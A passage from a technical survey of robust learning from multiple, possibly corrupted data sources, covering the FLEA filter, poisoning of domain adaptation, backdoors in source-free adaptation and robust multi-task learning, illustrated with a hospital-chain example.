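The proof resembles the one for the majority filter. Every clean file is close to all the clean files, so at least k files have low q-values, and the files FLEA keeps have q-values at least as low. A kept file is therefore close to more than half of all files, and at least one of those is clean. A forger's file can pass only if no predictor in the class has a very different error or parity gap on it than on a clean file.

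The constants make this guarantee much weaker in practice than it looks. The proof relies on a bound on how far the parity gap measured on one clean file can be from the true gap. For weighted scores of 20 measurements, 10,000 records per file, equal numbers of men and women, and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.2, which is uninformative because two parity gaps can never differ by more than 2. It falls to 0.1 only when each file has about 35 million records. The bound is even larger when one group is a small minority, because it depends on the number of records from that group. For files of ordinary size, the evidence for FLEA therefore comes from experiments.

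### Estimating the distances in practice

The exact distances also cannot be obtained, so Iofinova and colleagues estimate the discrepancy as described earlier, by flipping one file's labels and training a classifier on both files together.

The learner estimates the disparity in a similar way. The parity gap on the first file is largest if a predictor flags every man and no woman, and the gap on the second is lowest if it flags every woman and no man. So the learner trains a classifier to predict the recorded sex in the first file and the opposite of the recorded sex in the second. It gives the smaller group's records more weight so that both groups count equally, then measures the classifier's parity gap on each file.

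If both files are clean, flipping the sexes in the second hospital's file makes the two halves of the training data contradict each other. The classifier cannot do well on both, and its two parity gaps will be similar. If the second hospital has already swapped the sexes, flipping them again corrects them. The classifier can then learn to recognise men from the rest of their records, and the two gaps will be far apart.

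Comparing every pair of sources takes two classifiers per pair, which is 20 for five sources and would be almost a million for 1,000. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that comparing random subsets might avoid this.

The theorem assumes exact distances, so it does not directly cover the program that people would run, which estimates them with a trained classifier. These estimates can only be too low, so clean files still score low. But if training misses the one predictor that would expose a corrupted file, that file may also score low and displace a clean one. A forger who knows the chain's training routine could look for such a file.

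### The experiment on four datasets

The earlier accuracy figures for FLEA come from an experiment that also measured fairness. Iofinova and colleagues used census records (the adult dataset), criminal records from Florida (COMPAS), a survey of drug use, and German credit records. They split each training set at random into five equal files and let an adversary corrupt two of them. They tested eleven adversaries. One did nothing, one chose a strategy at random for each file, and the others reversed, shuffled, overwrote or replaced the labels, the recorded sexes or whole records.

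The learner was logistic regression with a penalty for a large parity gap. Fairness is 100% minus the size of the gap on clean test data, so a predictor that flags 60% of men and 50% of women has a fairness of 90%. Iofinova and colleagues averaged ten runs for each adversary and then reported the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness, which may come from different adversaries. The results for the adult dataset were:

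| Method | Worst accuracy (%) | Worst fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 66.2 | 77.6 |
| Majority vote of five separately trained classifiers | 69.9 | 90.9 |
| A method built for noisy group labels | 52.8 | 15.4 |
| A method that reweights sources and groups by their losses | 66.8 | 50.7 |
| The majority filter of 2020 | 69.3 | 77.6 |
| FLEA | 70.2 | 97.9 |
| Oracle, trained only on the three clean files | 70.3 | 98.2 |

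FLEA almost matched the oracle. A simple majority vote came next but was less reliable on other data. Its worst fairness on the credit records was 62.3%, compared with 78.7% for pooling. FLEA's worst fairness on the other three datasets was between 92.6% and 94.5%, always within two percentage points of the oracle's.

The method for noisy group labels did far worse than pooling. It uses distributionally robust optimisation to protect against errors in the recorded groups, but assumes the rest of each record is correct. Several of the adversaries violate that assumption.

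### Why the 2020 filter barely acts

On three of the four datasets, the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues gave exactly the same results as pooling. The filter rejects a file only if its discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, and almost any discrepancy in a small file could be due to chance.

The version in the experiment uses the threshold

√((8d · ln(2em/d) + 8 · ln(8N/δ)) / m)

with δ = 0.1. For the credit records, where each file has only 160 training examples, this comes to roughly 1.9. A discrepancy can never exceed 1, so the filter accepts everything. For COMPAS the threshold is roughly 0.8, which is below 1 but still too high. Linear classifiers are right about two thirds of the time on COMPAS, so even reversing every label in a file produces a discrepancy of only about a third.

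Each file in the adult dataset has about 7,800 training examples, and the threshold is roughly 0.6. The filter can catch some attacks on this dataset, which explains why its worst accuracy was three points higher than pooling's. Its worst fairness did not improve.

Iofinova and colleagues also ran FLEA with some of its distances switched off, which helps to separate the effect of the quantile rule from that of the new distances. The worst fairness in percent was:

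| | Adult | COMPAS | Drugs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, or the 2020 filter | 77.6 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 78.7 |
| Quantile rule with discrepancy only | 89.2 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| Quantile rule with all three distances | 98.2 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 93.8 |

The last row differs slightly from the main results because it comes from separate runs. On every dataset, more than half of the improvement came from ranking the files instead of applying a threshold. Many attacks on fairness also change the labels or other inputs, so they do raise the discrepancy, but not enough to cross the 2020 threshold. The new distances matter for the rest. Disbalance had little effect on real data when the other two distances were also used.

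FLEA's advantage over the 2020 filter also depends on the learner. When Iofinova and colleagues selected files with linear classifiers but trained boosted decision trees on the adult data, the 2020 filter reached 77.5% accuracy and 90.9% fairness, close to FLEA's 77.9% and 92.1%.

### How far the comparison goes

The experiment shows that a method can do worse than no protection when the damage doesn't fit its assumptions, but not that modelling the damage is a mistake. A worst-case score of 15.4% could result from the method failing against one adversary or against all of them. Iofinova and colleagues acknowledge that the method for noisy group labels was meant for a different and easier problem. They also adapted it from another definition of fairness, using public code that implements only an approximate version. The method that reweights by losses aims to equalise losses between groups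 rather than achieve demographic parity.

If the only fault is a known rate of errors in the recorded sexes, a method that corrects for them can use all five files. FLEA would keep three, which raises the sampling error by about 30%. If every hospital has the same fault, FLEA cannot help because it has no sound file to compare the others with, but a correct noise model still can.

The lowest result against the eleven adversaries is not a true worst case either, because none of them looked for weaknesses in FLEA's estimated distances. Koh and colleagues broke data filters with attacks designed to pass them, but these experiments included no such attack on FLEA. The experiments do cover a good range of accidents, which is useful evidence for a chain that worries more about faulty import scripts than about forgers.

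### Poisoning domain adaptation

Domain adaptation has a more specific weakness, because it has to guess how labels carry over from one population to another. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, studied the methods mentioned earlier that transform source and target records until they look alike. They prove that, after the transformation,

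target error ≥ label mismatch − source error − total variation

Label mismatch measures how much the correct labels for the two populations disagree on records that now look the same. Total variation is the distance between the transformed source and target records. The learner can make the last two terms small with the data it has, but without target labels it can't tell whether it has matched the source classes to the correct target classes.

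A forger can exploit this by adding records to the source that look like target records but have false labels. In one test, Mehra and colleagues adapted classifiers from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits. They poisoned the source with handwritten digits whose labels were moved up by one, so that a two was labelled "three". The poison was 10% of the size of the target dataset. For comparison, they also tried poisoning with mislabelled house numbers. The table gives the accuracy of four adaptation methods on handwritten digits.

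| | Clean data | Mislabelled house numbers added | Mislabelled handwritten digits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 78.1% | 70.3% | 1.5% |
| CDAN | 79.2% | 73.7% | 12.3% |
| MCD | 96.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| SSL | 66.9% | 62.0% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so an accuracy of 1% means that the model has learned the forger's labelling almost perfectly. A classifier trained on the clean house numbers without adapting to the target reached 72.4%, far better than the poisoned methods.

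Mislabelled house numbers did less harm because the source already contained many correct labels for similar pictures. No correct labels offset the mislabelled handwritten digits, which were the only labelled examples that resembled the target. A backdoor has the same advantage when its trigger phrase never occurs in clean text. *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* likewise finds that a small amount of poison has little effect on a neural network's overall accuracy when training and test data come from the same distribution, but that this does not hold for domain adaptation.

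The attack was weaker on photographs of office objects, where the models started from a representation trained on a much larger collection of images. DANN's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 59.8% in one task. It fell from 64.7% to 17.6% in another, but there the target dataset was about five times as large as the source, so poison equal to 10% of the target was about half the size of the source.

Inspecting the source data by eye may not reveal the poison. Mehra and colleagues also blended target images faintly into source images, so that the poison looked like ordinary source data. In a task that used one collection of handwritten digits as the source and another as the target, a blend containing 10% of the target image reduced MCD's accuracy from 90.0% to 6.8%. CDAN was much more resistant and still reached 88.7% on that task when the blend contained 30%.

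In the hospital example, the forger adds records to the old hospital's file that resemble the new hospital's patients but have reversed outcomes. If the old hospital is the only labelled source, the chain has no other file to check those outcomes against. With a majority of clean sources, the chain could detect the forgery only if the clean files also contained enough patients of that kind.

### Poisoning without labels

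An adversary can also attack adaptation through unlabelled data. In source-free adaptation, the learner receives a trained model instead of the source data and adjusts that model to unlabelled target records. In *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) added a hidden pattern to target images of one class to make the adapted model assign that class to any image containing the pattern.

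On photographs of office objects, a standard method called SHOT averaged 85.7% accuracy without poison. When the pattern was a faint cartoon image, accuracy was 85.4% and the attack succeeded 47.8% of the time. When the pattern was computed to mislead classifiers, accuracy was 85.0% and the attack succeeded 81.6% of the time. A chain that checked only accuracy would hardly notice either attack.

Sheng and colleagues also propose a defence, which gives less weight to classes whose predictions barely change when someone adds random noise to the images. It reduced the two success rates to 30.1% and 15.4%, but also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. *SSDA Secure Source Free Domain Adaptation (2023)* reports that a backdoor the source's owner plants in the model itself can survive honest adaptation to the target.

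Some models keep adapting while people use them, so one user's inputs affect the answers others receive. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger to such models by letting the attacker read the model's current parameters and other users' inputs, or insert all the poison before adaptation began. When they removed these powers, they found adaptation methods more robust than researchers had believed, although their own attack did more damage than earlier ones under the same limits. Work on such attacks continues, for example in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026).

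The multi-source model assumes that the adversary has the kind of knowledge Su and colleagues consider unrealistic. This assumption is suitable for proving a guarantee, but it makes the model unreliable for predicting how much harm an unprotected system will suffer.

### Modelling only part of the damage

*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It assumes that the sources and the target differ in how common each label is, but also allows for contaminated data. Its method weights the sources to estimate the target's label proportions robustly, then uses that estimate to build a classifier for the target.

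For the hospitals, label shift would mean that 10% of patients return at one hospital and 30% at another, but returning patients have similar records at both, and so do patients who don't return. The chain could then correct for the different return rates without also modeling the forged records. The correction would still be wrong if returning patients were mostly children at one honest hospital and mostly adults at another.

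## How to tell a falsified source from an unusual one

An honest hospital and a forger can send the same file. In the earlier example with five hospitals, two forgers marked patients with risk scores between 50 and 52 as "did not return", although such patients do return. Suppose instead that one of the two hospitals is honest, and its patients in this range don't return because nurses phone them after discharge. Its file can match the forged one record for record, so a filter that uses only the files must treat the two hospitals alike. A strict filter drops honest hospitals with unusual patients, while a lenient one accepts forged files that fall within the range of honest variation. Methods that model the damage involve the same tradeoff, because they also rely on assumptions about how honest sources differ.

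### How far honest sources may differ

In this model, the distribution of a clean source differs from the target distribution by at most η, the heterogeneity, in total variation distance.

Iofinova and colleagues give an example in which a learner makes errors even though every source is honest. Risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the target population, everyone who scores at least 0.5 returns, but at the hospitals only those who score at least 0.5 + η do. The two distributions differ only for patients between these thresholds, who make up a fraction η of the total, so the total variation distance is η. A learner with unlimited honest data puts its cut-off at 0.5 + η and is wrong about a fraction η of future patients, or 2% if η = 0.02. No learner can guarantee a smaller error, because the same data also fit a target whose threshold is 0.5 + 2η, and any predictor is wrong about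 at least a fraction η of the patients in one of the two cases.

The same term appears when a phone company estimates word frequencies from batches. Honest users differ here too, and Qiao and Valiant mention that some have wider fingers and so make different typing errors. They prove that, even with infinitely many batches, no method can get its error below

2η + α/√(2m)

with probability greater than one half. This error adds up the mistakes in all the individual probabilities, which gives twice the total variation. In total variation, the floor is therefore η + α/√(8m). With η = 0.02 and α = 0.2, honest variety accounts for more of this floor than the adversary does as soon as each batch has 13 words. With 10,000 words per batch, the adversary's term is only 0.0007, but the other term is still 0.02.

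An adversary can also exploit the differences between honest sources. Konstantinov and colleagues designed their majority filter for clean sources with identical distributions. If two honest hospitals can each differ from the target by η in opposite directions, the filter needs a threshold 2η higher to keep both. Ignoring sampling error, a forged file can then pass even if it shifts some predictor's error by 3η, and the same averaging argument as before bounds the excess risk by 2η from the honest differences plus 4αη from the forgeries. With η = 0.02 and α = 0.3, these terms are 4 and 2.4 percentage points, and longer files reduce neither. The chain would also have to know η to set the threshold.

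FLEA avoids that last problem because it ranks the files instead of applying a threshold. Iofinova and colleagues believe that the term proportional to η in its error bounds is unavoidable. When the clean sources differ, the theorem also requires

18η < τ

where τ is the smaller group's share of the population, and η must limit the differences within each group as well as overall. If men and women are equally common, η has to be below 0.028. For a minority of 10%, it has to be below 0.0056. These are strict conditions. A hospital whose share of patients over 65 is three percentage points above the target's already violates the weaker one.

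### A test on 51 census files

Iofinova and colleagues used 2018 US census data to test FLEA on sources that differ from one another. They made 51 files, each with up to 10,000 people from one state, and let the same eleven adversaries as before corrupt between 5 and 25 of them. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness against any adversary, in percent.

| Corrupted files | Pooling | Majority vote | FLEA | Oracle |
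|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.4 / 93.4 | 74.9 / 97.1 | 75.4 / 99.4 | 75.2 / 99.5 |
| 20 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 75.3 / 99.7 |
| 25 | 58.2 / 73.9 | 65.8 / 60.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

FLEA matched the oracle almost exactly until the corrupted files were close to a majority. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that with 25 corrupted files, the differences between states and the sampling error in the estimated distances were together too large for FLEA to identify the right 26 files.

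FLEA's settings add to the difficulty because it keeps 26 files however many are corrupted. With 20 corrupted files, there are 31 clean ones, so FLEA can drop a few of these and still keep only clean files. With 25 corrupted files, there are exactly 26 clean ones, so each clean file that FLEA drops is replaced by a corrupted one.

The same setting makes FLEA discard at least 20 honest states when only five files are corrupted. It discards the files furthest from the others, so it is most likely to discard the most unusual states. This did not lower the overall scores, but an average over all the test data can hide lower scores in the states that FLEA discarded.

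### Different patients, one rule

The hospitals' patients may differ so much that no useful η exists. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) studies this case, assuming that the correct label for a given record is the same at every source. Its motivating example is speech recognition for users with different accents, where a system can have high average accuracy and still fail to understand some users. The learner must therefore reach low error for every honest source.

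Qiao proves that a single shared predictor cannot be guaranteed to be accurate for every honest source, even with unlimited data and only one adversary. Suppose two hospitals treat only patients with a rare syndrome that no other hospital sees. One reports that all of its patients returned, and the other that none did. The remaining hospitals are honest, but their records can't show which of the two is lying because they include no patients with the syndrome. A shared predictor has to give the same answer for both hospitals' patients, so it may be wrong for the honest hospital.

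The learner can solve this problem by giving each of the two hospitals a predictor that fits its own file. The honest hospital then gets a good predictor, and the forger's bad one is acceptable because the learner only has to be accurate for honest hospitals.

Training N predictors separately takes N times as much data as training one. Qiao's algorithm takes less:

1. Find a predictor that makes no mistakes on the files of at least 90% of the remaining hospitals.
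2. Test it on new records from each hospital, and assign it to every hospital where it does well. With high probability, at least half of the remaining hospitals leave in each round.
3. When adversaries could make up more than a tenth of the hospitals that remain, train a separate predictor for each of those.

If the number of sources N is at most proportional to the VC dimension, the total amount of data is on the order of αN + ln N times the data for one hospital, where α is the fraction of sources that are corrupted. For 1,000 sources with 1% corrupted, this is about 17 times, ignoring constants, instead of 1,000 times.

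Step 1 allows files to differ as long as one rule fits all the records in the group. A children's hospital can therefore stay in the group even though its patients are different, whereas a filter based on discrepancy might drop it for that difference alone.

Some of the extra data collection is unavoidable. Suppose only one honest hospital has patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, and αN forgers send files with the same kind of patients, each forger labelling them by a different made-up rule. The learner cannot tell which file is genuine, so to get a good predictor for the unusual hospital, it must collect enough records from all αN + 1 hospitals to train a predictor for each.

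The algorithm takes exponential time because it searches through groups of hospitals. Qiao conjectures that no fast method can do much better than training separately when the number of adversaries grows with N. The algorithm also requires that the learner can ask hospitals for more records and that honest labels contain no errors.

Label noise makes it expensive to serve every hospital even if all of them are honest. When the noise can take any form, the extra cost is modest. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) concludes that learning for several distributions needs about as much data as ordinary PAC learning. But ordinary learning can be much faster when the noise is limited, and Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this advantage does not carry over. In one of their settings, a random quarter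 of the labels at every hospital are wrong, and the same predictor is best for all hospitals. Learning it for one hospital to within ε takes about d/ε records, but learning for N hospitals takes at least the order of

d/ε + N · min(1/ε², d/ε)

The second term comes from checking whether a predictor is good enough for a hospital. The learner has to distinguish an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε, which takes about 1/ε² records. Alternatively, it can learn that hospital's rule from scratch with d/ε records. For d = 21 and ε = 0.01, checking takes 10,000 records and learning from scratch takes 2,100, so hospitals save no records by cooperating. For d = 1,000 with the same ε, ten hospitals need about 200,000 records together, compared with a million if each learns alone.

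### Attacks with correctly labelled records

A forger can do harm without sending a single record that looks wrong. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, allow honest sources to have different distributions. Their adversary controls a fraction α of the sources, uses only correct labels, and must keep each corrupted source's data within a distance p of its honest data. Suppose a certain bad outcome, such as a mistake about one particular patient, has probability μ without an attack. The adversary can always raise this to

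μ^(1 − pα)

With μ = 5% and α = 0.2, the probability rises to 5.3% if p = 0.1 and to 9.1% if p = 1, where the distance does not limit the adversary.

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), an earlier version of the work, describes an attack in which the adversary draws a record from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the adversary sends the record. Otherwise it draws another and repeats the simulation. An honest hospital could have sent any of these records, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the attack.

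Konstantinov and colleagues point out that learning is much harder here than in their own model, because honest sources have different distributions. The attack does not contradict their theorem. When similar hospitals send long files, a poor predictor is very unlikely, even under this attack. With α = 0.2 and p = 1, the attack raises a probability of one in a million to about 16 in a million. It matters more for outcomes that were already uncertain, such as the prediction for a patient close to the cut-off.

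### A separate model for each source

The chain can avoid some of these decisions by training one model per hospital and limiting how much the models influence each other. Statisticians call this multi-task learning. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (Duan and Wang, 2022) assumes that most sources are similar and that a fraction α may be arbitrary. The learner need not know which sources are arbitrary, how many there are, or how similar the rest are. The method fits each model to its own source's data, with a penalty proportional to the model's distance from a common centre, and chooses the centre and the models together.

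Suppose ten hospitals each estimate their average length of stay. Nine have averages between 3.9 and 4.1 days, with a mean of 4.0, and the tenth, a children's hospital, averages 6.0. If the penalty has strength 0.3, the centre is 4.03 days. The nine similar hospitals all receive this value, while the children's hospital receives 5.7, because the penalty cannot move an estimate more than 0.3 from the source's own average.

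If a forger reporting an average of 600 days replaces the children's hospital, the centre is still 4.03, so the other nine hospitals get exactly the same estimates as before. Pooling would give 4.2 days with the children's hospital and 63.6 with the forger. The method doesn't require deciding whether the tenth hospital is unusual or dishonest, because either way it protects the others and leaves the tenth with roughly the estimate its own data would give.

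For estimating averages, the error for each similar source is at most of the order of

1/√(Nm) + min(η, 1/√m) + α/√m

apart from logarithms. Here η is the largest distance between a similar source's true average and a common value, in units of the standard deviation of single records. An honest but unusual source has an error of order 1/√m, about the same as if it had learned alone. Duan and Wang prove that no method can do better on average over all sources, apart from a logarithmic factor, even if it knows α and η.

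When files are long, even a small difference η between the similar hospitals can cancel the benefit of cooperation. With N = 10, m = 10,000 and α = 0.2, the three terms add up to 0.005 if η = 0, which is half the error of learning alone. If η = 0.005, they add up to 0.010, the same as the error of learning alone. A hospital also cannot calculate from the data how much it has gained, because its estimate of η would be off by about 1/√m, which is as large as any possible gain.

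For predictors with many measurements, Duan and Wang's guarantee requires every file to contain enough variation in every direction. If two measurements almost always rise and fall together, a file shows little about their separate weights, and the bound gets worse. With 20 measurements spread evenly over a sphere, the bound on squared error grows by a factor of at least 400. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) penalizes differences between predictions instead of differences between weights, so weights that barely affect a hospital's predictions barely matter. The gain from cooperation then requires only that the variation in each hospital's records is reasonably close to the average over the similar hospitals. Where it isn't, the method still does about as well as learning alone.

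Hospitals can also be similar in a looser sense. Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, assume that honest sources use nearly the same few combinations of measurements but may weight these combinations differently. All hospitals might rely on one frailty score, for example, though it predicts returns much better at some than at others. With one such score built from q measurements, one of their methods has an error of at most the order of

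√(q/(Nm)) + 1/√m + η + α√(q/m)

where η now measures how far the hospitals' scores differ. The error never exceeds the order of √(q/m), the error of learning alone. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, q = 20, α = 0.1 and η = 0, the bound is 0.019, compared with 0.045 alone. This method has no known fast algorithm. A faster one is optimal when every source is honest, but its bound has a term of order √α that does not shrink with more data. With 10% of the sources corrupted, it guarantees no gain at all.

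These methods are safe but gain little when many sources are bad. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (Huang, Feng and Ying, 2025) reports good results with up to 80% of the sources contaminated. The method fits a model to each source separately, then keeps every combination of measurements that stands out from the noise across the fitted models. It then pulls each source's model towards the combinations it kept. Contaminated sources can add useless combinations but cannot remove the ones that honest sources share.

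This does not violate the one-half limit for a single predictor, because each source keeps a model fitted to its own data and the learner never has to choose between two groups that contradict each other. However, each source needs enough data to fit its own model. Huang and colleagues explicitly do not distinguish between outlying, contaminated and attacked sources, and their examples include medical centres that are merely atypical.

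### Who pays when a filter drops an honest hospital

Suppose a chain has 50 hospitals of equal size, 49 for adults and one for children, and half of the patients in each are female. The target is the mix of all their patients. An adult hospital lacks only the children, so its distribution is 0.02 from the target, while the children's hospital is 0.98 away. If the children's hospital counts as corrupted, FLEA's theorem applies with η = 0.02 and allows an extra error of order 0.02. Children make up 2% of the patients, so if the filter removes their records, the predictor could be wrong about every child without violating the guarantee.

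The choice of robust method also affects which sources get worse results. *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) compares two versions of a method that finds the main directions in which each source's data vary. In simulations with 20 related sources and up to 25 outlying ones, one version did better on the related sources, and the other did better across all sources when the outlying data were heavy-tailed. A hospital chain that compared the two only on its typical hospitals would choose the version that works less well for the unusual ones.

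Fitting a separate model for each hospital is one way to avoid excluding any of them. But an unusual hospital still has to rely on its own records, which is a disadvantage if it has few. With 400 records in each of ten files, α = 0.2 and η = 0, Duan and Wang's rate is about 0.026 for a typical hospital and 0.05 for an unusual one. The chain must also know which hospital's model to use for each future patient.

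Another response is to exclude a file only if it contradicts the others, as Qiao's algorithm does. A forger can get around this by inventing patients of a kind no other hospital has seen. If the predictors can handle such patients separately, the damage is mostly limited to patients of that kind, whom other hospitals rarely treat. That may be acceptable if the error is accidental, but an attacker can exploit these rare cases to plant a backdoor.

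The chain can also check a suspicious file before discarding it. If 10% of a hospital's outcomes are false, 30 randomly chosen records have a 96% chance of including at least one false outcome. Phoning 30 patients takes little effort compared with the harm of losing 10,000 records, and FLEA's ranking shows which files to check first. If the records prove genuine, the difference is a domain adaptation problem. The chain can then keep the children's file and add age to the predictor's inputs so these records don't distort predictions about adults.
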